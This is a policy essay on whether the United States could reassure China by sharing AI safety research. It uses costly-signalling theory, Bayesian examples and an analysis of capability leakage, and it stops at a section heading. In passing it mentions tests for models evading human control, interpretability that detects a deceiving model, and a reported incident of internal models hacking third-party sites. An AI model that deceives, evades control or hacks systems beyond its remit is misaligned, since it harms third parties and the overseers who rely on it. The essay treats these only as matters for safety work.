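# Sharing AI safety research with rival states as a reassurance gesture

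## What the proposal is and why states would consider it

The proposal is for a state that leads in artificial intelligence to share some of its AI safety research with a rival government, partly to reassure the rival that it seeks safety rather than dominance. The research would include methods for making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for danger, and protecting them from theft or misuse. The discussion mostly concerns the United States and China, whose best systems are some months behind the American ones. Nearly everyone who argues for such sharing also has other reasons, usually better developed than reassurance, and much of the difficulty in judging the idea comes from this mix of reasons.

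If Washington gave Beijing its method for testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, the package might contain a set of laboratory problems, instructions for getting a model to try its hardest at them, a scoring guide, and the score above which American developers withhold a model. Chinese laboratories could start using it within weeks. But Beijing would learn little about American aims, because any American government would fear an epidemic started with the help of a Chinese model, whatever it planned to do with its own AI. Officials in Beijing could not tell from the package whether Washington didn't mind China being safe or was trying to slow Chinese releases by getting Chinese regulators to adopt a demanding test.

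### Why a leading state would need to reassure anyone

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm or move faster in response and everyone ends up worse off. This can happen even if no state is aggressive. AI fits the pattern well because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's, and outsiders cannot see which use its owners intend.

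American language can add to China's suspicion. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the American goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Beijing also doesn't clearly distinguish American companies from the American state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to work cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Americans misread China too. Many assume that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of that story.

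In the worst case Patell and Guest describe, a government expects its rival to gain overwhelming power from AI and use it to threaten that government's survival, so it might attack first or cut corners to keep up. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but the fear of it could still be enough to start a war.

Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to threaten it. The rival has to work out whether it faces a security-seeking state, which wants to be safe and would accept the rival being safe too, or a dominance-seeking state, which wants a decisive advantage and would use it. Both will claim to have peaceful aims, so scholars call such claims cheap talk. The term covers any statement or act that is as easy for a hostile state as for a peaceful one, and so reveals little about aims. Private diplomatic assurances are the textbook example.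 A costly signal is an act that reveals more, because a hostile state would have to give up too much to imitate it. Deep cuts in one's own weapons are an example, since a state planning an attack would need those weapons.

The word "costly" can mislead here, because what Beijing learns from a gift depends on how likely a security-seeking Washington would be to make it, relative to a dominance-seeking one. Beijing would learn little from even an expensive gift that both would readily make. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking the two equally likely. If a security-seeking Washington would hand over the pathogen test nine times in ten, and a dominance-seeking Washington eight times in ten, receiving the test should raise Beijing's estimate of peaceful aims from 50 per cent to about 53. If a dominance-seeking Washington would hand it over only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 90 per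 cent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whatever the actual likelihoods are.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, gave the standard theory of when trustworthy states are more likely than untrustworthy ones to make a reassuring gesture. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The gesture exposes the sender to a small risk that a state less interested in cooperation would not take. Offensive realists doubt that this gets far in practice, because they hold that states must always assume the worst about one another, which condemns even two peaceful states to compete. Their critics answer that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture risky enough to be believed but not so risky that it dares not make it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe this dispute, note how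 little empirical work exists on reassurance between states, and test Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Recommending that states share safety research as reassurance implies that sharing it is risky enough to be believed but not too risky for a peaceful state to attempt.

### What a government could hand over

Safety research is a loose family of work, and the members differ a good deal in what they would give away.

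Alignment is work on making AI systems behave as intended. The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as its example of a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

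Evaluation means testing whether systems are dangerous. The pathogen test is one example, and a test of whether a model can escape its operator's control would be another.

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. A government might share a way to detect the internal activity that accompanies a false answer, so that developers could catch a model deceiving them without relying on what it writes.

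Security covers protection from theft or misuse, such as a procedure for guarding the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Some security work helps everyone. If the American government paid to repair flaws in open-source code, the freely available software that much of the world's computing runs on, Chinese users would get the repairs too.

Lists of things to exchange tend to mix these. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests sharing testing protocols, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures), alignment methods, and techniques for keeping models under control. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting, so that the United States does not accidentally advance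 Chinese capabilities. That would be prudent, but a template for incident reports would offer only modest reassurance to a state that fears its rival's intentions.

In the United States, companies build the most advanced AI systems and do much of the safety research on them. To share that research with a rival state, the government would have to buy it, order its release or persuade the companies to release it. Proposals usually name "the United States" as the one sharing the research, without specifying how the government would obtain it.

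### Three motives that proposals run together

One reason to help a rival with safety is self-protection. A dangerous model can harm people far from where it was trained, who may have had no say in how carefully it was tested. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about a Chinese developer doing so. If so, China has as much reason to want safe American models as the United States has to want safe Chinese ones.

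Another reason to share research is to pool effort. Two countries working on the same unsolved problem can divide the labour or learn from each other's results. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER, an international fusion project, as cases where rivals combined money and expertise that none of them wanted to supply alone. ITER is years behind schedule, however, so pooling effort does not guarantee speed.

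The remaining motive, and the subject here, is to show peaceful intent. It is easy to confuse with the more modest aim of letting each side see what the other is doing. Bucknall and colleagues give the Open Skies Treaty as an example of the second aim. Its members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, which reduced uncertainty and so the danger of escalation by mistake. A state that sends a pathogen test, by contrast, is asking the recipient to draw a conclusion about its character without letting anyone check what it has.

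That conclusion is weaker if sharing also protects Washington. If Washington gains from safer Chinese models whatever its plans for its own, it would send the pathogen test about as readily if it sought dominance as if it sought security, and Beijing's estimate would end up near 53 per cent. Patell and Guest make a similar point about money spent on making models follow written rules of conduct. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so the spending has limited value as a signal unless a public promise of restraint goes with it. A formal model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows the general problem from the receiver's side. A state that dependably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate, which makes their cooperation poorer evidence of good intentions.

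An American president who wanted to share safety research would have to convince Congress that it served American interests, and Chinese officials would follow the same hearings. The more convincing the president's case was, the less they could infer about American restraint from the decision to share.

The sender's self-interest at least makes the research more trustworthy, because a state that fears Chinese AI accidents has little reason to share a safety test that does not work. Beijing could therefore use the research with some confidence while learning almost nothing about the sender's plans.

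### Where the idea came from

The idea entered the AI debate through an analogy with nuclear weapons. In 2020 Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison appeals to people in this field because the United States shared knowledge of such locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The podcast Eye on AI (2020) interviewed him that May about his work there on cooperation among allies. The analogy rests on self-protection. A state wants its rival's weapons locked because an unauthorised launch could hit its own territory.

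The NSCAI's final report, in 2021, applied this idea to autonomous weapons. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to fund features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming such weapons. "If appropriate", they added, the United States could share these methods with Russia and China to prevent the weapons from spreading or escaping control. The aim was again self-protection, but the commissioners said in a note that they did not know whether AI had any equivalent of a PAL, meaning a technology that would reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised escalation without also making the weapon much more effective.

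Reassurance appears in a different recommendation in the chapter. The commissioners wanted Washington to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and thought this could calm rivals' fears of a surprise attack enabled by AI. They saw shared technology as a way to keep other countries' weapons under control, not to reassure rivals about American aims.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), published in July as the two governments prepared for official talks on AI. Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would meet to exchange warnings about emerging threats and ways of detecting and containing dangerous capabilities. His two examples of tests worth sharing are for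 the discovery of novel pathogens and for deliberate evasion of human control. He accepts that some safety methods would also help a rival build stronger systems, but he would still want an adversary to adopt one that made its models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

Most of this is self-protection, with some pooling. Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in testing may come from China, and that Americans could learn from how Chinese regulators register and test models. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser controls on chip exports, he thinks the Americans should walk away. He wants the talks to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks, but he considers trust between the two powers currently unrealistic and unnecessary.

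Sharing safety research could ease the fear that a rival is reckless. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none, and an afternoon of technical discussion can reveal whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. But a careful state may still be hostile, and if it is, its care makes it more formidable.

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress made a more far-reaching proposal than Sheehan's, with the same motive. It wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control. Under the heading "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust", it argues that the United States might gain from publishing some of this research even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could build the results into models that people everywhere download.

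The plainest appeal to reassurance predates both of these. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) write that Washington should try to "reassure Beijing" that it does not mean to destabilise Chinese authority, and should signal interest in jointly developing guardrails to keep either side's systems from causing a catastrophe. They argue that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they may skimp on safety, pour resources into a single national champion, or go to war. In their account, reassuring Beijing also protects Americans, because Chinese leaders who feel secure have room to take precautions and build safer models.

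Brundage and Werner do not want to share everything. They regard capabilities and safety as deeply intertwined and expect the two governments would have to strike a balance. One step they suggest to show that America is not racing recklessly towards an AI war is repairing open-source code on a large scale, as a security investment in the global interest. They do not ask whether a government bent on dominance would do the same. It might well, since its own ministries and companies run on that code.

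## Whether sharing safety research costs enough to be believed

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows what Beijing would learn if Washington shared safety research or refused to. Suppose Beijing is 40 per cent sure that Washington is security-seeking. It expects a security-seeking Washington to share safety research 90 per cent of the time, and a dominance-seeking one 80 per cent of the time. (These figures, like those in later calculations, are illustrative.) Out of 100 such cases, a security-seeking Washington would share in 36 and a dominance-seeking one in 48, for a total of 84. If Washington shares, Beijing should therefore raise its estimate that Washington is security-seeking to 36 in 84, or about 43 per cent, an increase of three percentage points.

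Beijing would learn much more from a refusal. Washington refuses in 16 of the 100 cases and is security-seeking in only 4 of those, so Beijing's estimate should fall to 25 per cent. The effects are unequal because Beijing's possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the 40 per cent it started with. If Beijing expects Washington to share most of the time, sharing can move its estimate only slightly, while a refusal can move it a lot. The same is true of any routine gesture. If the two governments had exchanged safety tests every spring for ten years, the eleventh exchange would offer little reassurance, but cancelling it would cause alarm.

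If Beijing instead puts a dominance-seeker's chance of sharing at 20 per cent, Washington would share in only 48 cases out of 100, and it would be security-seeking in 36 of those 48. Seeing Washington share should then raise Beijing's estimate that it is security-seeking from 40 per cent to 75 per cent. So for sharing to reassure Beijing, Beijing needs some reason to think that a dominance-seeker would have kept the research to itself.

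### What would stop a dominance-seeker from sharing

One such reason is that the research would help China catch up. Some safety research does this and some doesn't, but suppose that a particular gift costs the giver L months of its lead, and that the giver values each month at k. In return it gains b from having a safer rival, and r from being trusted, compared with how the rival would treat it if it refused. A government will share if b + r is greater than k × L, or in other words if

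L < (b + r) / k.

The gain from being trusted, r, depends on what Beijing could do if it distrusted Washington. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a state has reason to reassure a rival only when the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt that state. If Beijing could neither race harder nor strike first, Washington would gain nothing by reassuring it.

The value of a month of lead, k, should be higher for a dominance-seeker than for the other kind of government. Both want to be ahead, but a dominance-seeker means to use its lead to overpower its rival. This difference serves the same role as Kydd's condition that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

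Let b be 2 and r be 3 for both kinds of government, and let k be 1 for a security-seeker and 4 for a dominance-seeker. One unit is the value of a month of lead to a security-seeker. A security-seeker will then share any research that shortens its lead by less than 5 months, and a dominance-seeker will share any that shortens its lead by less than 1.25 months.

| Months of lead lost | Security-seeker's net gain | Dominance-seeker's net gain | Who shares |
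|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1 | Both |
| 3 | +2 | −7 | Only the security-seeker |
| 6 | −1 | −19 | Neither |

Between 1.25 and 5 months, one kind of government would make the gift and the other would refuse. Beijing could then be certain about Washington's aims after either response, if it knew all these numbers.

Beijing would therefore learn little about US intentions from harmless research. If sharing a pathogen test didn't reduce the US lead at all, a US government would hand it over whether or not it intended restraint. Yet the usual advice for designing an exchange is to pick research that gives away as little capability as possible. Sheehan's example of a method worth giving to an adversary is attractive for this reason. But if officials exclude everything that would reduce the US lead, nothing they share can show restraint.

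A larger b makes a given gift less informative. Suppose Washington comes to believe that an accident with a Chinese model could kill Americans, and b rises from 2 to 7. A dominance-seeker will now share anything that shortens its lead by less than 2.5 months, and a security-seeker anything that shortens it by less than 10. Both would now make a 2-month gift that only a security-seeker would have made before. Washington could still prove its intentions to Beijing, and would be willing to, but it would have to give up more of its lead because of the same self-interest that makes sharing easy to defend in Congress.

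A generous response from Beijing has the same effect. If Beijing rewarded gifts generously enough to raise r from 3 to 8, the thresholds would again be 2.5 and 10 months. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that rewards cooperation less learns more from it, but gives up the cooperation that a hostile state would have offered to get the reward.

### Where the condition can fail

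The separation depends on the security-seeker being fairly relaxed about its lead. Yoder points out that the acts scholars usually recommend for reassurance, such as cutting forces or agreeing to arms control on unfavourable terms, make even a well-meaning state more vulnerable to the receiver and to third parties. Honest states therefore hesitate and offer only small gestures, which dishonest states can copy. If a security-seeking Washington feared what Beijing would do with a lead of its own, it might value each month at 3 and give up at most 1.67 months. The only informative gifts would then shorten its lead by between 1.25 and 1.67 months, and nobody can measure an AI lead precisely enough to aim for that range.

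Beijing also has to know roughly how much of its lead Washington gave up by sharing the research. If Washington gave up three months but Chinese officials thought the research was worth two weeks, they would conclude that any American government would have shared it. Washington could try to correct them, but it would also want Congress to think the sacrifice was small.

The most doubtful assumption is that both kinds of government gain equally from being trusted. A dominance-seeker may gain much more, because a rival that feels safe gives it time to build up the advantage it wants. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a dominance-seeker and 3 to a security-seeker. The dominance-seeker will then share research if it loses less than 3 months by doing so, and a rival can recognize a security-seeker only by its willingness to lose between 3 and 5 months. If being trusted is worth 18 to the dominance-seeker,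 six times the security-seeker's gain, both governments will accept losses of up to 5 months, and the rival can't tell them apart by what they share. Above 18, the dominance-seeker would accept a larger loss than the security-seeker.

The United States once had the same difficulty judging China's intentions. In the early 2000s, as Yoder recounts, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. Some American observers argued that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, because cooperation kept its economy growing and discouraged the United States from containing it. China could hardly reassure them, since they expected its behaviour to change once it was strong. If AI now promises a large increase in American power, Chinese officials can make the same argument about any safety research the United States shares.

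In models of reassurance, the greediest states tend to lack such patience and reveal their aims early, because they would rather take what they want than wait for it. This is little help if they want an AI capability that nobody has built yet, since a state seeking dominance has nothing to take in the meantime.

Even if a government sacrifices something by sharing safety research, Beijing may not learn about the intentions it worries about. Yoder points out that some cooperative acts could stem from a state's aims on any of several issues, some of which matter much more to the receiver than others. For instance, a government's views on epidemics are weak evidence about whether it would use advanced AI against the Communist Party's rule.

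Some evidence suggests that people respond to costly gestures roughly as the theory predicts. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But an experimenter can set the payoffs in a laboratory game, whereas Beijing would have to guess how much Washington values a month's lead.

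### Four ways to pay for a signal

So far this section has treated the cost as a single number, but it also matters when the giver bears it and whether later behaviour changes it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses these two questions to sort costly signals into four kinds. Scholars had previously worked with only two, sunk costs and tying hands.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Quek's illustration | Nearest form of sharing |
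|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | A one-off gift |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | A standing programme |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A threat made in public, which is embarrassing to abandon | A public pledge |
| Reducible | Now, with some of the cost recovered if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly | A deposit that the sender loses if it turns aggressive |

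A one-off gift is mostly a sunk cost. Once Beijing has the research, nothing Washington does afterward, good or bad, changes what it has given up. Quek notes that real signals usually mix several kinds of cost, and this one does too, because Washington gives up the research at once but loses its lead over the following months, as Chinese developers use the research.

A programme in which American researchers send their latest safety work every six months has instalment costs, which are spread over time. Quek divides these into costs that the sender cannot escape and costs that it could stop paying. A research programme belongs in the second group, since Congress can cut its budget or a new president can close it. A sceptical Beijing would count only the instalments it expected to receive. To make the later ones believable, Washington would need to add something, such as a law or a public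 promise that would be embarrassing to break.

A public pledge ties a government's hands, meaning that the government loses something only if it breaks the pledge. Ronald Reagan's offer in the 1980s to share missile defences with the Soviet Union was such a pledge, about a technology that did not yet exist.

A US president could promise to send China every new safety test within 30 days, and a government seeking dominance could fully keep that promise while preparing to overpower China. To constrain itself in the way that matters, Washington would have to promise not to use AI to threaten China's survival. Sharing research might accompany that promise but can't replace it.

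Reducible costs did best in Quek's experiments, but none of the usual proposals for sharing safety research involves one, because a state that shares knowledge can't get it back as a reward for good conduct.

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The small dip at 2 could easily be chance. Tied hands and instalments also showed no gain in belief from a cost of 2, and with instalments even a cost of 10 wasn't clearly more convincing than a cost of 0. With reducible costs, the average rating rose at each step,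 from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

Small sacrifices earn no more trust than none at all, so a government that gives away a little of its lead by sharing safety research may gain no trust in return. One explanation is that people take a small sacrifice as a sign that the sender was unwilling to make an adequate one.

However, Quek's participants were judging threats, and he told them exactly what each threat had cost. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found that members of Israel's parliament also took costly signals seriously, which makes it less likely that Quek's results reflect only how ordinary citizens think. But the legislators were also judging whether a state was resolved to fight, and people may be slower to believe that a rival is harmless than that it is dangerous.

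CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, brought the four kinds of costly signal into AI policy in October 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*. Most of its examples were things a country or company does at home. Public commitments to test models tie hands, money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, and continuing to verify claims about AI systems or account for chips in data centres is an instalment cost. CSET classed investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost, since it can pay for itself over time. But a state seeking dominance would recover that cost too, because any government benefits from understanding its own models. To reassure a rival, the cost would have to be one that a state could recover only by showing restraint.

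CSET also examined how states signalled their intentions on military AI, how the American government promoted "democratic AI", and how companies released large language models. The second case showed that a signal can have unplanned costs. By tying AI to democratic values, the government risked alienating partners who did not share them and inviting charges of hypocrisy.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* offers its most useful lesson for safety research when it notes that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that public and private messages are powerful when they agree. If the American government sent Beijing an alignment method while the company that invented it was promising investors a permanent American lead, Chinese officials would have to decide which message to believe. CSET was mainly concerned with misunderstandings between states competing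 to deploy AI, so it did not need to settle whether the four kinds of cost would still make a signal believable if one state expected AI to make it overwhelmingly powerful.

### Why up-front costs fail when the prize is large

Patell and Guest study that question with a set of formal models. State A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone indefinitely. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival, State B, does not. A first sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it leaves B worse off than a war would.

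Suppose the cost of war to A, c, is 4, the value to an aggressive A of dominating B, V, is 6, and A can spend money on a signal that will persuade B not to attack. A restrained A would pay up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 10, because it would avoid the same war and then dominate B. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one, so B can learn nothing from A's payment. The result holds for any positive values of c and V. It also holds for instalments, since A owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

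The proof assumes that a given loss hurts both kinds of state equally, as burning a billion dollars might. That assumption fails for lead if the aggressive state values lead more than the other kind does. In this example the aggressive state would gain 2.5 times as much from calming B, so giving up lead could show B which kind of state it faces only if a month of lead was worth more than 2.5 times as much to the aggressive state as to the other.

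The models also assume that A will obtain the advantage if B does not attack. But A becomes less likely to obtain it if sharing research gives away a substantial part of its lead. Beijing might then feel safer because Washington would find it harder to dominate China, even if Beijing had learned nothing about Washington's character. Patell and Guest treat preserving a balance of power, so that nobody gets a decisive advantage, as a separate strategy from "restraint", a term they reserve for declining to use such an advantage. A large gift of research could therefore calm Beijing more by narrowing the gap than by revealing American aims, and the American officials most opposed to helping China would object to it because it narrows the gap.

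Tying hands works differently in the models. If breaking a promise costs at least V, even an aggressive A will make the promise and keep it. B still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it doesn't need to, because neither kind will attack. Reducible costs can have the same effect. Either would reveal A's character only if an aggressive A preferred an immediate war both to breaking its promise and to leaving its advantage unused. It might if it feared that B would soon build powerful AI of its own.

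A large enough penalty for breaking a promise is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it. Foreign governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. Yoder reports that in existing experiments, the public punishes leaders less for abandoning assurances than for abandoning threats, or doesn't punish them at all.

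Patell and Guest's most concrete remedy is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it attacked. They suggest using AI chips housed in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could run their models on the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the owners could keep using the chips. It might still fail if the chips were worth too little compared with what the United States could win with a powerful AI, or if that AI could help it take the chips back. Even so, chips have an advantage over safety research as a guarantee, because no one can confiscate a safety test that the United States has already given away.

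### What a gift today shows about tomorrow

Even a gift that revealed American intentions perfectly would reveal them only as they stand now. Patell and Guest divide this problem in two.

The "power-shift problem" is that AI may change what the United States can do. Washington cooperates today under many constraints, including dependence on trade and fear of retaliation. Beijing cannot assume that Washington would behave the same way if AI removed them. Financial penalties may also become less of a deterrent. If AI made the American economy several times larger, a sum that would be painful to forfeit in 2026 might later seem trivial.

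The type-shift problem is that the United States' intentions may change. Presidents leave office, and the same president may want different things once dominance looks achievable. In the formal version, a restrained state A becomes aggressive with probability p before it obtains its advantage. Its rival B holds back only if p is no greater than c, the harm B would suffer from a war, divided by the harm it would suffer if A exploited the advantage. If war would do B 10 units of harm and domination 100, B holds back only if it puts the chance of such a change at 10 per cent or less. A Chinese official looking ahead to the next American presidential election might easily put it higher.

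A standing programme has the advantage that whoever is in office makes each new delivery of research, so Beijing gets fresh evidence of current aims instead of relying on what an earlier president wanted. Patell and Guest make this point about regular diplomacy, which can show that a country's aims have not changed. But as the opening calculation showed, routine deliveries are weak evidence while they continue, and Beijing would learn most if they stopped.

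Most of the measures Patell and Guest propose are meant to bind future American governments. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave, and making those documents hard to change. They would also give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes and more say over the use of force. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, but an attack carried out by AI might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

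More speculatively, they discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They compare these with permissive action links, but note that such a lock restrains individuals, not the government that owns the weapon. Alignment research has the same limitation, because it helps a developer make a model do what its operators want. If the operators want to dominate another country, a well-aligned model will be more useful to them.

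Such measures can also alarm the state they are supposed to calm. If Washington suddenly tightened the rules for AI-derived weapons, Beijing might infer that the United States was about to acquire them. Sharing research on containing a dangerous capability could also backfire, since Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans knew so much about the capability because they had developed it.

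### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest allow that reassurance could still work. They model the hardest case, in which everyone knows that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In reality, Beijing may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten China's survival. Each doubt makes Beijing less inclined to attack, so the United States might need to change Beijing's beliefs only a little.

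Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Together, these give a 15 per cent chance of disaster, which is high enough to prompt a strike if Beijing would strike at anything over 10 per cent, as in the previous example. The weak gift from the opening calculation, which raised Beijing's belief in peaceful aims from 40 to 43 per cent, would lower the chance of disaster only to about 14 per cent. The strong gift, which raised that belief to 75 per cent, would lower it to about 6 per cent.

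If Beijing had started just above 10 per cent, even the weak gift might have been enough, and at 5 per cent no gift would have been necessary. Whether a modest gesture prevents a war therefore depends on how close the rival already is to starting one, which the giver is unlikely to know. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures because each may be inadequate alone. They add that if Beijing expects to catch up, the reassurance only has to last until it does.

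Reassurance could also affect decisions short of war. As Yoder notes, American uncertainty about China's rise led Washington to hedge rather than attack. A government can hedge a little more or less, for example by changing how much it spends on catching up or how many weeks it tests a model before release. If Beijing adjusts in this way, a gift that moves its beliefs by three points might make it slightly more cautious even when war is a remote prospect. The effect would be hard to detect, and a government that had given up months of its lead might reasonably feel that it had gained too little in return.

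### Showing understanding instead of good intentions

Sheehan's more modest aim, to build confidence in what the other side understands rather than in what it intends, would avoid the problem. Officials who have worked on a danger can discuss how they test for it, which tests failed and what they changed afterwards, and officials without that experience will struggle to take part in that discussion.

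Sharing safety research can show that a government has done the work, even if sharing it involves no sacrifice. A government that has done the work can demonstrate it easily, while one that hasn't would find the demonstration hard to fake, whatever its aims. Washington could share research without giving up any of its lead and still show Beijing that American developers know how to test for a dangerous capability. Self-interest makes America's claim to have done the work more plausible, because a country that fears accidents has every reason to understand them.

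Sharing safety research would help most if Beijing's main worry were an American accident. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, sets a more demanding standard. Outsiders should be confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let others steal the means to cause one. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. Safety research can provide evidence about accidents but offers little about the other concerns. Even on accidents, it shows only that the developer knows how to be careful, and Sheehan acknowledges that understanding a risk does not guarantee acting on it.

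American developers could offer better evidence by running the tests on their own unreleased models and showing Chinese officials the results. The results might establish that the developers take the precautions they recommend, but would also reveal what the models can do. Brundage warns that the information needed to prove that an AI system is benign may compromise the security of whoever provides it.

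## What shared safety research reveals about building stronger models

How much of its lead Washington would lose by sharing safety research depends on capability leakage, meaning how much the research helps the recipient build stronger systems. RAND describes three ways this can happen. A safety method may directly improve a model's performance, a test for a dangerous skill may help a developer train that skill, and a discovery about how models work may suggest a more efficient design. Officials could at least try to estimate how much a finished method improves performance before sharing it. A discovery about how models work is harder to judge because it may look harmless at first and lead to stronger models only years later.

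### Methods that make models better as well as safer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that also makes models more useful. People prefer answers that are correct and clear, not just harmless, so training on their preferences improves both usefulness and behavior, and a developer can't easily get one effect without the other. The method also works with any set of preferences. As RAND points out, a developer could use it to make a model uphold freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

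Chinese developers have used this method for years, so Washington would reveal nothing new by sharing it now. Its possible successors matter more. Human ratings become a poor guide once models do work that people can't reliably check, so researchers are looking for other ways to supervise them, an effort called scalable oversight. A developer who could tell whether a model's proof was sound, without being able to write the proof, could catch a model that was cheating, and could also reward sound proofs to train the model to produce more of them.

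For this reason, some critics regard scalable oversight as capabilities research for a later stage of AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found support for that view. Researchers were testing such methods on difficult question-answering, and many turned out to be ways of answering questions better. If that pattern holds, the alignment method that safety researchers most want could also be the one a leading state would be most reluctant to share.

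### Tests that double as training material

A test for a dangerous skill has two main parts, a set of tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them. A developer needs the same two parts to train a skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the tasks many times, and training pushes it towards whatever scored well. In RAND's example, a developer could take a test that measures how much a model can help with offensive cyber operations and use it to teach a model those operations.

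A safety test consisting of a hundred fixed questions makes poor training material, because a model can memorise the answers without learning anything general. A system that generates new tasks and scores them automatically would be much more useful for training. Even a test too small for training lets a developer measure progress, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that this could help someone deliberately build the dangerous capability being tested.

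The instructions for getting a model's best performance on a safety test can reveal more than the test's tasks do. Testers need them because a model that does badly when asked casually may do much better with the right prompt, and a test that misses this will understate the danger. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved performance on many tasks and which developers now build into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. If Washington sent Beijing a pathogen test with good instructions of this kind, the instructions might improve Chinese models' performance on tasks unrelated to biology.

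Letting the other side use a test without seeing it could limit the leakage. Bucknall and colleagues cite early versions of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. Chinese developers could then submit a model and receive a score. But they would have to trust whoever ran the environment with an unreleased model, and they would learn little about how to design their own tests.

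Sheehan accepts that learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it. If technical exchanges look too risky, he suggests that the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing instead.

### From induction heads to Kimi K3

RAND reports that interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, but doesn't name any. The early steps of one case are well documented.

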